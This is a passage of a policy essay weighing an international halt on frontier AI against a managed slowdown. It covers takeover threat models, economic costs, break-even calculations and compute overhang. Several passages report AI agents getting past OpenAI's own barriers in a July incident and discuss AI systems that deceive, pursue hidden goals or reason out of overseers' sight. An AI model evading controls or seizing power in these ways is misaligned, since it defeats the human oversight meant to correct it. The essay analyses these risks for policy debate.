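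Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that safety can come from outside controls instead of the model's aims. Banks don't rely on every employee being honest, and AI companies can likewise limit access, monitor activity and keep the means to switch a system off. The July incident partly supports both sides. OpenAI's barriers failed against its own agents, but the company then shut down part of its training infrastructure, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Outside controls eventually worked, although these agents were not trying very hard to avoid being switched off. Nobody knows whether such controls would work on much more capable agents.

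### Failure could be irreversible

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument is roughly as follows. Companies train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with. Training strengthens whatever produces good results, and a system that gets good results across many unfamiliar situations will act as if it has goals. Those goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended, just as evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without humans who might interfere. A superintelligent system could overcome human resistance, so everyone would die.

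In this account, the failure is permanent because engineers get only one try. They can test their methods as often as they like on systems too weak to take over, but eventually they have to trust the same methods with a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't repair after launch.

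Critics have attacked most of these steps. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect and test what they are training and adjust the training as they go. MacAskill also pointed out that an AI system's aims might be somewhat wrong without leading it to seize power. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the "one try" claim depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book does little to establish. If capability grows in small steps, the first systems to attempt something terrible will be bad at it, and people will learn from the attempt. The Hugging Face attack fits Collier's picture quite well, because the agents did limited damage, outsiders reconstructed what had happened, and OpenAI changed its procedures.

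The gradual picture is persuasive as long as the steps are small and people have time between them. In the race that *AI 2040* describes, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Developers might get only a few rounds of learning, and they would be handing more and more of that learning over to the systems they were trying to understand. The third premise is therefore much weaker without the first, since someone who expects slow progress can reasonably expect to survive the early mistakes.

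The premise also requires the disaster to be irreversible, with AI systems that people can no longer switch off or outcompete. Not every disaster would meet that condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He treats this as catastrophic, and it would be, but countries recover from losses of that size.

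The argument for a halt doesn't require Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Greenblatt, one of the more optimistic *AI 2040* authors, still puts the chance of an AI takeover in a race at 45 percent. Most governments wouldn't tolerate even a tenth of that risk in any other industry. A government can also restart development if halting it was a mistake, but nobody can undo a takeover.

### More time would make success more likely

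Mythos is a powerful Anthropic model from 2026. Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making it safe if the world had paused AI in 2023. The answer is probably not very much. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, because the models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. Trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can now learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

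Researchers would have plenty to do under a halt. They could study the parameters of existing models for years to learn how a model represents its aims and how to tell when it is lying. They could examine saved versions of old models, as Højmark and colleagues did, to see when bad tendencies appear. They could also plant a flaw on purpose and test whether their tools find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, failed. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on small open models. None of this work needs a new frontier model, although MIRI's draft agreement would make researchers seek approval for the larger training runs.

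During a halt, researchers could not test whether their methods work on systems more capable than the ones they have. They can imitate the problem, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but the imitation may leave out whatever matters most. The July attack, for example, required many capable agents working together, and work on the chatbots of 2023 would not have produced anything like it. If each generation of models fails in new ways, researchers will learn less each year from a long halt at one level of capability. Nobody has measured how quickly this decline would happen, so estimates of how long a halt should last are not much better than guesses.

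In Lifland's figures for the other plans, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises with the number of years gained. In those years, people work alongside AI systems that have already automated coding. A year gained under Plan S could be a good deal less useful because the systems would be weaker, so the figures may give less support than they seem to for gaining as much time as possible.

Supporters of a slowdown favor it mainly because millions of expert-level AI systems could do far more alignment research than the few people who work on it today. When Tabarrok described Plan A as a pause, Larsen replied that it recommends "scaling quickly to AIs that are as capable as top human experts" and pausing only then.

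Soares doubts that this would help. In the reaction that Zvi reprints, Soares predicts that people who work with AI on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the right answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people with a project to finish won't want to hear it. There is some evidence that working with AI could lead to wrong answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans. So AI is still poor at judging which research is worth doing, though it can already improve a number that somebody has defined. A related difficulty is that Plan A eventually relies on AI systems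 to work through deep philosophical questions. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, one of the plan's authors called the difficulty of making AI competent at this "a big concern" that the team should have thought about more carefully.

### Measures short of a halt would not be enough

Many people who want AI to advance more slowly don't want it to stop. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also hopes for a slowdown. To argue for a halt rather than a slowdown, one has to show that gentler measures would fail.

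One worry is that companies will work around any partial restriction, even without bad intentions. OpenAI's September report gives an example. In early August, the company found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, so the total hardly changed. This was one week at one company, and experiments on weaker models may well be safer. But chips are too valuable to leave idle, so a government that restricts one kind of research should expect other kinds to grow.

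Plan A also gives officials more chances to make a mistake, because they have to approve one new model after another. Suppose for illustration that each approval carries a 2 percent chance of letting through a model that escapes control, and that the chances are independent. After 20 approvals, the probability of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

Real approvals wouldn't be independent, and officials might get better with practice. They might also get worse, if companies learn what to write in a safety case or if a long run without accidents makes everyone relax. A rule against training any new frontier model is easier to state and defend in public, but that advantage lasts only as long as the halt. If development ever resumes, officials will face the same approval decisions, presumably with better tools.

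Buterin proposes a compromise between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. Both sides would agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic, and would become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them happened by a certain date. Each side could accept this because it expects to be proved right. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many supposed red lines AI developers have already crossed with little hesitation. Supporters of a halt also object that if AI systems become uncontrollable soon after they automate research, there may be no economic warning, because mass unemployment takes years to develop and the dangerous period may last only months.

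A serious objection from supporters of a slowdown is that a halt could leave the world worse prepared when it ends. If an agreement collapses after three years, researchers will have worked with steadily better AI under a slowdown, but only with old models under a halt. The slowdown will also have brought the world closer to dangerous capabilities and left far more chips available for the race that follows. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong essay, questions whether a faster intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous, and predicts that the risk will depend on how much people have learned about alignment by then. If that's right, the extra knowledge from Plan A justifies the risk from its extra chips, unless Soares is right that much of that knowledge would be wrong.

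Soares thinks that Plan A probably wouldn't work as written, but that attempting it might produce evidence alarming enough to convince world leaders to switch to Plan S.

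## What a halt would cost

A halt would delay medical and scientific advances, slow economic growth, depress stock markets, weaken the United States' position in AI, and give governments new powers over computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI researchers, lists the drawbacks of its own proposal as forgone benefits, "some pathways for authoritarian risk", the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse.

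The loss depends partly on how much more people can get out of the models they would keep. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the economist and former White House adviser Jason Furman says that people use only a small part of what current models can do. He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI, and most have not yet used it on any scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that it has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. A columnist at Semafor concludes that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided that companies build enough data centres. That seems plausible, but the small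 gains so far could also mean that existing models have less to offer than their admirers think.

### Medicine and science

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has a personal reason to dislike delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. A halt would add only the deaths that better AI would have prevented. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a halt that delays the whole process by a year would lead to about six million additional deaths. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. This doesn't make the toll of a halt much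 smaller, because the trials would take as long as before and every later stage would still arrive a year late.

Scientists could keep using existing models during a halt, and MIRI's draft encourages specialised AI for work such as drug discovery, so a halt wouldn't delay all research. The loss is whatever medicine would gain from more capable general models, which is very hard to estimate. If curing Alzheimer's disease takes something close to superintelligence, for example, the cure would be delayed by the full length of the halt, but the delay could be short if a cure mostly takes good data and many trials.

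### Lost growth

Predictions of how fast AI will make the economy grow vary enormously. Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable guess, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

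One reason for slower growth is what economists call weak links. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains them in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article. Tasks that people still do at the old speed hold back the whole economy, just as they hold back AI research. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent if AI automates nearly all the weak links, but that this could take decades. (Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, though the company first made contact after the article was finished.)

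These figures are rough estimates of what a ten-year halt would cost. In the table, 2 percent is the historical rate, and 2.5 percent assumes that existing AI continues to spread.

| Growth without a halt | Growth during the halt | Income after ten years, compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2% | 22% lower |
| 4.5% | 2.5% | 18% lower |
| 10% | 2% | 53% lower |
| 10% | 2.5% | 51% lower |

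Even in the first row, people would be 22 percent richer at the end of the halt than at the beginning. They would give up further gains, which is still a serious loss for anyone who is poor now.

*AI 2040* predicts far more growth than any of these rows. Rodriguez and Cox describe growth under Plan A as "roughly doubling every year". If that is right, choosing Plan S over Plan A would be extremely expensive. But AI that can produce such growth is also much more dangerous than AI that raises growth to 4 percent, so people who expect it have a stronger reason to want a halt as well as more to lose from one. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has less to lose from a halt, but also very little reason to support it.

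### How far markets would fall

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom has raised GDP so far. Building and equipping data centres has raised it by only about 0.3 percent. The spending is much larger, at roughly $840 billion a year or 2.5 percent of GDP, but most of the equipment is imported, so buying it doesn't add to American output. The boom has also pushed up share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, or some $200 billion a year.

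If the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's simulation shows growth falling by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, far short of a recession. The simulation excludes productivity gains from AI, and Furman cautions that it is one model and "not the definitive truth".

Plan S might do less damage than this to construction, because customers would still want computing power for existing models. The damage to finance could be worse. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) adds that companies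 are paying for more of the boom with debt, in forms that hide the risk. A halt would wipe out many of the expected profits almost immediately. If large borrowers then defaulted, the downturn could be much deeper than Furman's simulation suggests.

Readers of *AI 2040* argued about the size of the market crash in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One reader proposed a harsher variant of Plan S, in which governments destroy a large share of AI chips along with the factories and machines that make them. The reader thought restarting the race would then take 10 to 20 years. The reader also guessed that market losses would be at most about twice those under Plan A, because Plan A would also stop the growth that investors had already priced in.

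Another participant objected that delaying explosive growth by a hundred years must be more than twice as bad as delaying it by ten. The arithmetic supports this. If investors discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*, a delay of *n* years destroys this share of their present value:

1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ.

At a 2 percent discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces the value by 18 percent and a hundred-year delay reduces it by 86 percent, nearly five times as much. The ratio falls to two only at a discount rate of about 7 percent. Plan A also allows plenty of growth during the ten-year delay.

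The first reader agreed but noted that Plan A begins with a complete shutdown of training. Investors wouldn't know whether governments would ever lift it, so the initial crash might still be 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash from destroying the supply chain. The reply was that investors would also see a good chance of the shutdown ending soon, and that 30 percent was perhaps double the right figure. The crash under Plan S, which leaves the chips and factories intact, would presumably fall somewhere in between.

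A president would have to announce a halt knowing that share prices would fall the same day, which makes the crash a bigger political obstacle than its economic size would suggest. But the crash is a poor measure of what society would lose from a halt. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they leave out most of what patients and customers would lose. They also leave out most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, because investors who bet on one would not survive to collect.

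### The American lead

MIRI's researchers say that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimate that this lead is small enough for the nearest Chinese company to close in around six months if the United States paused alone.

An agreement that also binds China would at first keep the American lead at its current size. American companies would keep their better models, and the draft's limits would stop Chinese companies from training equivalents. But the United States would give up the chance to get further ahead and to turn its advantage in chips into an economic or military one. It would also have to share control of the agreement with China and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they might learn commercial or military secrets.

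Amodei warns that declining to build AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a strong objection to an American halt that China ignores, but a much weaker one if China halts too. America's lead over China would matter most if China cheated successfully, because it would determine how long the United States had to notice and respond. Otherwise, the lead's value depends on whether anyone can align a superintelligence, since a country gains nothing from building one first if nobody can align it.

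### Government power over computing

Under MIRI's draft, governments would monitor researchers with the relevant skills as well as chips and training runs. Scher and colleagues put the number of such researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check that these researchers weren't doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse all of these measures.

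They reply that governments already do similar things. The United States inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports, restricts the publication of nuclear research and extensively surveils people, including its own residents. They suggest limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring transparency. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

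The comparison with superintelligence is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it isn't, the world would have accepted the surveillance without escaping the danger that was meant to justify it. Governments already have some of these powers, but that is little comfort to people who worry about surveillance, since they generally think there is too much of it now. The draft's strongest protection is probably its narrow reach, since most people don't do AI research or own anything close to sixteen H100s.

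Some supporters of a halt would go much further. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one wanted governments to dissolve the AI companies, make it illegal to train as an AI researcher, and in the meantime punish researchers for sharing discoveries. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The second objection matters because a halt depends on the public understanding those risks.

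### Models of when to stop and when to go ahead

Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh AI's benefits against the chance of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but with a 1 percent chance each year that the AI kills everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, the planner should run the AI for about 40 years and then stop. By then, income would have risen roughly fifty-fold, and humanity would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction.

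That answer is alarming, but according to Bostrom's summary of the literature, it changes greatly with how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value faster, the planner should stop much earlier. If AI also helps people live longer, the planner should accept much more risk.

The planner in Jones's model can't make AI safer by waiting, though doing so is the main purpose of a halt. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow this. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code, after which a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

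Bostrom's model deals with delay directly. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a person who wanted to maximise expected lifespan should then accept any risk of annihilation below

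1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The most startling result depends largely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. This table gives the delays Bostrom finds best for several starting levels of risk. In each cell, the first figure is based on valuing all future years equally, and the second on discounting them by 3 percent a year.

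| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None / none | None / none | None / 29 years | 14 / 76 years |
| 10% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

Each year's fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 20 percent to 18 percent. The best delay is often short when safety research goes very well, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it goes badly, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

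Bostrom also considers what happens if research speeds up once scientists can study a system that is ready to launch. In that case, it is often best to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it. This is closer to Plan A than to Plan S, which would stop development before such a system exists.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, though at 58 he has more to gain from early medical breakthroughs than most people. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy.

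A bigger limitation is that the model leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom says other considerations would have to be weighed before deciding what was best overall. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the defence was that counting only existing people might be one part of a fuller ethical view. Caring about one's children favours a longer delay, while caring about one's elderly parents favours a shorter one.

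### A break-even calculation

A small extension of Bostrom's model makes it possible to include future generations. It uses five quantities:

- *T* is the length of the halt in years.
- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead now.
- *D* is the amount by which the halt lowers that chance.
- *s* is the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of one in which superintelligence goes well.
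- *k* is the yearly rate at which waiting uses up the benefits. It equals the discount rate plus the yearly chance that the people who count die before the benefits arrive.

Call the value of a good outcome 1. Going ahead now is then worth 1 − p. A halt is worth s(1 − e⁻ᵏᵀ) for the years of waiting, plus e⁻ᵏᵀ(1 − p + D) for the later attempt. The two are equal when

D = (eᵏᵀ − 1) × (1 − p − s).

A halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than this. The next table shows the reduction needed, in percentage points, if *p* is 20 percent. The rows for people alive today use Bostrom's lifespans. The rows for all generations assume, for illustration, that a good superintelligence makes each year of life on Earth twice as valuable, and that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year.

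| Who counts | Discount rate | 1-year halt | 5-year halt | 10-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0% | 2.0 | 10.3 | 21.9 |
| People alive today | 3% | 1.4 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| All generations | 0% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| All generations | 3% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

In the top row, a ten-year halt would have to lower the risk by more than the entire 20 percent, so on those assumptions even a halt that eliminated the risk wouldn't be worth it. For someone who gives all generations equal weight, the same halt needs to lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point. Discounting strengthens the case for a halt if only existing people count, because it reduces the value of living for centuries, but weakens the case if all generations count, because it reduces the value of the long future that a halt protects.

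The benefit of a halt is harder to estimate. If safety research cut the risk by 10 percent a year, halts of one, five and ten years would lower it by 2.0, 8.2 and 13.0 percentage points. A five-year halt would then pass in every row except the top one, and a ten-year halt would pass only if all generations count. But if research on old models cut the risk by just 1 percent a year, the reductions would be 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9 points, and a halt would pass only for someone who counts all generations and doesn't discount.

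The case for a halt is much stronger if the starting risk is higher. At 50 percent, a ten-year halt in the top row needs to lower the risk by 13.4 points, and safety research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year would lower it by 32.6 points. The case is also stronger if successful superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the ten-year halt in the top row would then need to lower the risk by just 3.8 points.

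The formula leaves out the American lead and the danger of government abuse, though a rough estimate of the second is easy to add. If the new powers over computing had a 1 percent chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and that would be about as bad as the catastrophe, the halt would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about one more percentage point. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the risk of dictatorship could matter more than all the lost growth and delayed medicine in the table. Such a person also has a strong reason to want the powers kept narrow, even if that weakens enforcement somewhat.

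## Whether a halt would last and what would follow it

The break-even calculation assumes that a halt lasts as long as governments intend and then ends in an orderly way. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their coauthors object to Plan S mainly because they think the deal would probably break down eventually and the race would then start again. By that point the halt would have slowed growth and delayed new medicines, perhaps with little benefit.

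### How likely a breakdown is

The AI Futures Project estimated this risk for Plan A in a supplement on how the deal might decline. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the estimate as a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's authors, rounds this to 50 percent.

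The risk would probably vary from year to year, but if it were constant, 48 percent over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year, 28 percent over five years and 73 percent over twenty. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the deal would become more stable once lie detectors work well on people, because officials who planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. The essay gives this about a 70 percent chance of happening in time.

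*Five counterintuitive insights* takes the 50 percent figure as a reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S. But the figure is an estimate for Plan A, and a halt could be either more durable or less. In the Plan A story, Americans receive a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, which would make the deal easier to defend at elections. Plan S offers no comparable benefit, and *Plan A by AI 2040* expects it to be less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly. However, 80,000 Hours reports the view that even AI frozen at today's level would change society about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years.

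Plan A would also shift the balance of power. In the scenario, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. Friedman thinks Washington would balk at this, but that if a deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. A halt would face the same objection from Beijing, since it would keep China in second place while it lasted.

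Friedman's more general point applies to both plans. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give its next government a reason to keep accepting the rule. The Washington Naval Treaty, which MIRI's researchers cite as a precedent for strict limits, lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the naval race resumed.

### Compute overhang after a ten-year halt

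If a halt breaks down, what follows depends partly on what accumulated during it. Nobody trains frontier models during a halt, but factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, a developer can use all of these advances at once, so a single training run can produce progress that would normally have taken years. This stored potential is called compute overhang.

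A rough measure of the jump is

(chips at the end ÷ chips at the start) × (efficiency of methods at the end ÷ at the start),

where "chips" means total computing power. The measure assumes that the developer trains for as long as before and gets the same share of the world's chips.

Take a ten-year halt and three possibilities for the chips:

- Production continues. If customers spend a constant amount each year and computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14.
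- Governments freeze production, except to replace broken chips. The stock stays the same.
- Production stops entirely and chips wear out. A reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. With an average life of five years and a constant failure rate, e⁻¹⁰ᐟ⁵ of the stock is left after ten years, or about 14 percent.

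Algorithms could also improve during a halt. Assume, as earlier, that they normally make training three times as efficient each year. Ten years of research at a tenth of the normal speed, as in the Plan S story, would then make training three times as efficient in total. If the research ban were widely evaded and work continued at half speed, training would become 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient.

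| Chips during the halt | Jump if research runs at a tenth of its old speed | Jump if research runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Production continues | 41-fold (16 months) | 3,350-fold (3 years) |
| Stock stays constant | 3-fold (5 months) | 243-fold (2 years) |
| Stock wears out | 0.4-fold (4 months behind) | 33-fold (15 months) |

The times in brackets show how long developers would have taken to make the same gain at the pre-halt pace, when training compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold each year.

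The jumps in the middle column are smaller than readers might expect from the word "overhang". Even with the factories running for ten years, the first big training run would bring only 16 months of ordinary progress, though all at once. The last column is more worrying because it shows a large jump if research continues at half speed, even after six-sevenths of the world's chips wear out. A halt that controlled hardware well and research badly could therefore still end abruptly.

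All of this depends on rough inputs. The five-year lifetime is one reader's guess, and a government that expected the deal to fail could store spare chips. The figure in the first row would be lower under MIRI's draft because it limits chip design and production.

Extra chips would also speed up any automated research that followed the halt. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go 6 times slower with a tenth of the compute, and Larsen gives an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Suppose the explosion would take a year with the chips that existed when the halt began, and that the same relationship holds for more compute as well as less. The explosion would then take about seven weeks after ten years of continued chip production, or nearly five years if the stock of chips had worn down instead. Using the ends of Larsen's interval, these estimates become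 5 to 12 weeks and 3 to 6 years.

Seven weeks is probably too short. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay pointed out that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take time however many chips there are. Five years may be too long, since countries that had resumed racing would use the time to build new chips.

### What each plan gains before a breakdown

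If both deals are likely to fail at some point, a comparison of the plans has to consider what state the world would be in when each deal failed. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to that state. Solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, but large numbers of capable AI systems could do that research faster. Researchers also need to study the right kind of system. Those who had spent a long pause on AI safety before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have had to discard most of their work.

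A slowdown also lets governments accept what the essay calls a safety tax, the loss of efficiency from choosing a safer method. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers (often called "neuralese") might be more efficient, but people couldn't check its reasoning by reading it. Under Plan A, governments could ban neuralese models and use more chips to reach the same capability with models that reason in words. Under Plan S, there would be no new models for which to make this trade-off.

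The essay estimates the chance of "a great future" at 95 percent after a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent after a crude ten-year slowdown that limits compute without making room for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. None of these scenarios is Plan S, although the crude slowdown shares some of its faults. Even assuming good execution, 95 percent is high by the group's standards. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

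Tom Davidson at Forethought makes the strongest criticism of Plan A on this point, comparing its growing stock of chips to dry tinder. He assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At the scenario's rate of growth, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The commenter's objection about waiting for experiments applies even more strongly to the last figure, but a government might still have only weeks to react instead of a year.

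Companies under Plan A also publish their algorithms, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Anyone who left the deal could use the forbidden ones immediately. Many more companies and countries would have large data centres by then, so many more could start an intelligence explosion.

An early breakdown looks especially bad in the scenario because the chips arrive well before most of the safety benefits they are supposed to make possible. Most of the first hundredfold growth in computing power comes between 2030 and 2033. AI doesn't match top human experts until around 2035, lie detectors for AI become reliable in 2037, and alignment becomes a mature science in 2038. If the deal took effect in 2030 with the constant 6 percent yearly risk, it would have about a 40 percent chance of failing before 2038. If governments had chosen Plan S instead and it had failed in 2033,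 they would have had less useful safety research but faced a much slower race.

Plan A's answer to this problem is what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres built after the deal would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep working. According to *Five counterintuitive insights*, if the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres so that its rival couldn't seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips set aside at the start.

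Davidson doubts that either country would go through with destroying the other's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could join the race and keep its data centres, or destroy the American ones and lose its own. Destroying them would be ruinous, particularly since the factories and robots that could rebuild them would have to be destroyed too, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. A few days' hesitation might be too long. Friedman adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres give each side a reason to strike first, or to act on a false alarm. Plan S doesn't need this arrangement, because it doesn't involve building the extra chips.

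How much Plan A's build-up of chips matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. As Davidson notes, if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly changes the risk. People who think a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion have the most reason to fear the build-up, but they also have the least reason to want a halt.

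A failed halt could itself do harm. *Five counterintuitive insights* warns that a premature or badly run slowdown can use up political will and a country's lead over its rivals without reducing the danger. The same author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Governments could make it hard to restart the AI race if the halt under Plan S ended. The reader who proposed destroying chips and factories also wanted governments to scrap the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the equipment for building those machines. The companies' teams would disperse so that their know-how was lost. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to revive the deal.

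One advantage of the proposal is that factories are physical objects. The reader trusted governments to control factories competently but had much less faith that they could control research.

One *AI 2040* author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world that had given up its own chips. Such a project could spend ten years improving its methods and come close to automating AI research. The reader replied that the hidden chips would wear out, and that a project without a large robot industry around it would struggle to turn a clever AI into military power. The author didn't think the answer was obvious.

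Another participant objected that even if the later race were slow, the deal would have benefited people much less than Plan A. The reader answered that the world might improve by itself, as Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 get on as well as France and Germany do now, they will be better placed to restart AI development carefully. That is a lot to hope for from a treaty, and the same century in Europe included the Second World War.

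Dismantling also conflicts with Plan S's promise to leave existing AI running. In the wear-out case, people would have only a seventh of today's computing power after ten years, and less every year after that. A milder version, in which governments stop making new lithography machines, retire the old ones and buy back chips, would reach the same point more gradually. But the same machines make the processors in phones and laptops, so a strict ban could push ordinary computing back to roughly its 2005 level. It would be much harder to win support for that than for a halt most people barely notice.

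### Restricting compute while research continues

Governments could instead limit the supply of chips and leave research alone. This would slow AI development rather than halt it, but it would deal with the same overhang. Larsen lists one version, "GPU arms control", among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Under it, countries would agree to limit their stock of AI chips or the number they add each year.

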